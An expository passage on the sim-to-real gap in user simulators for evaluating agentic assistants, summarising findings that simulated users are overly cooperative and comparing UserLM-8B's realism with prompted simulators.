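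Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators that role-play users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave most of their information at the start and seldom objected to the assistant's errors. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. A network trained on users who volunteer so much could wrongly learn that users have no preferences beyond those they mention.

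Training on human data does not guarantee realism either. UserLM-8B, whose training method Suh and colleagues used for their fine-tuned simulator, scored only 62.0 in this comparison, below many models that were just told to play a user. It was trained on general conversations with chatbots, which may be a poor guide to how people talk to an airline. For language-model assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues propose prompting a language model to act as the person, "possibly" with fine-tuning on real conversations. Suh and colleagues' results suggest that the fine-tuning is necessary, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the conversations should come from the task the assistant will perform.
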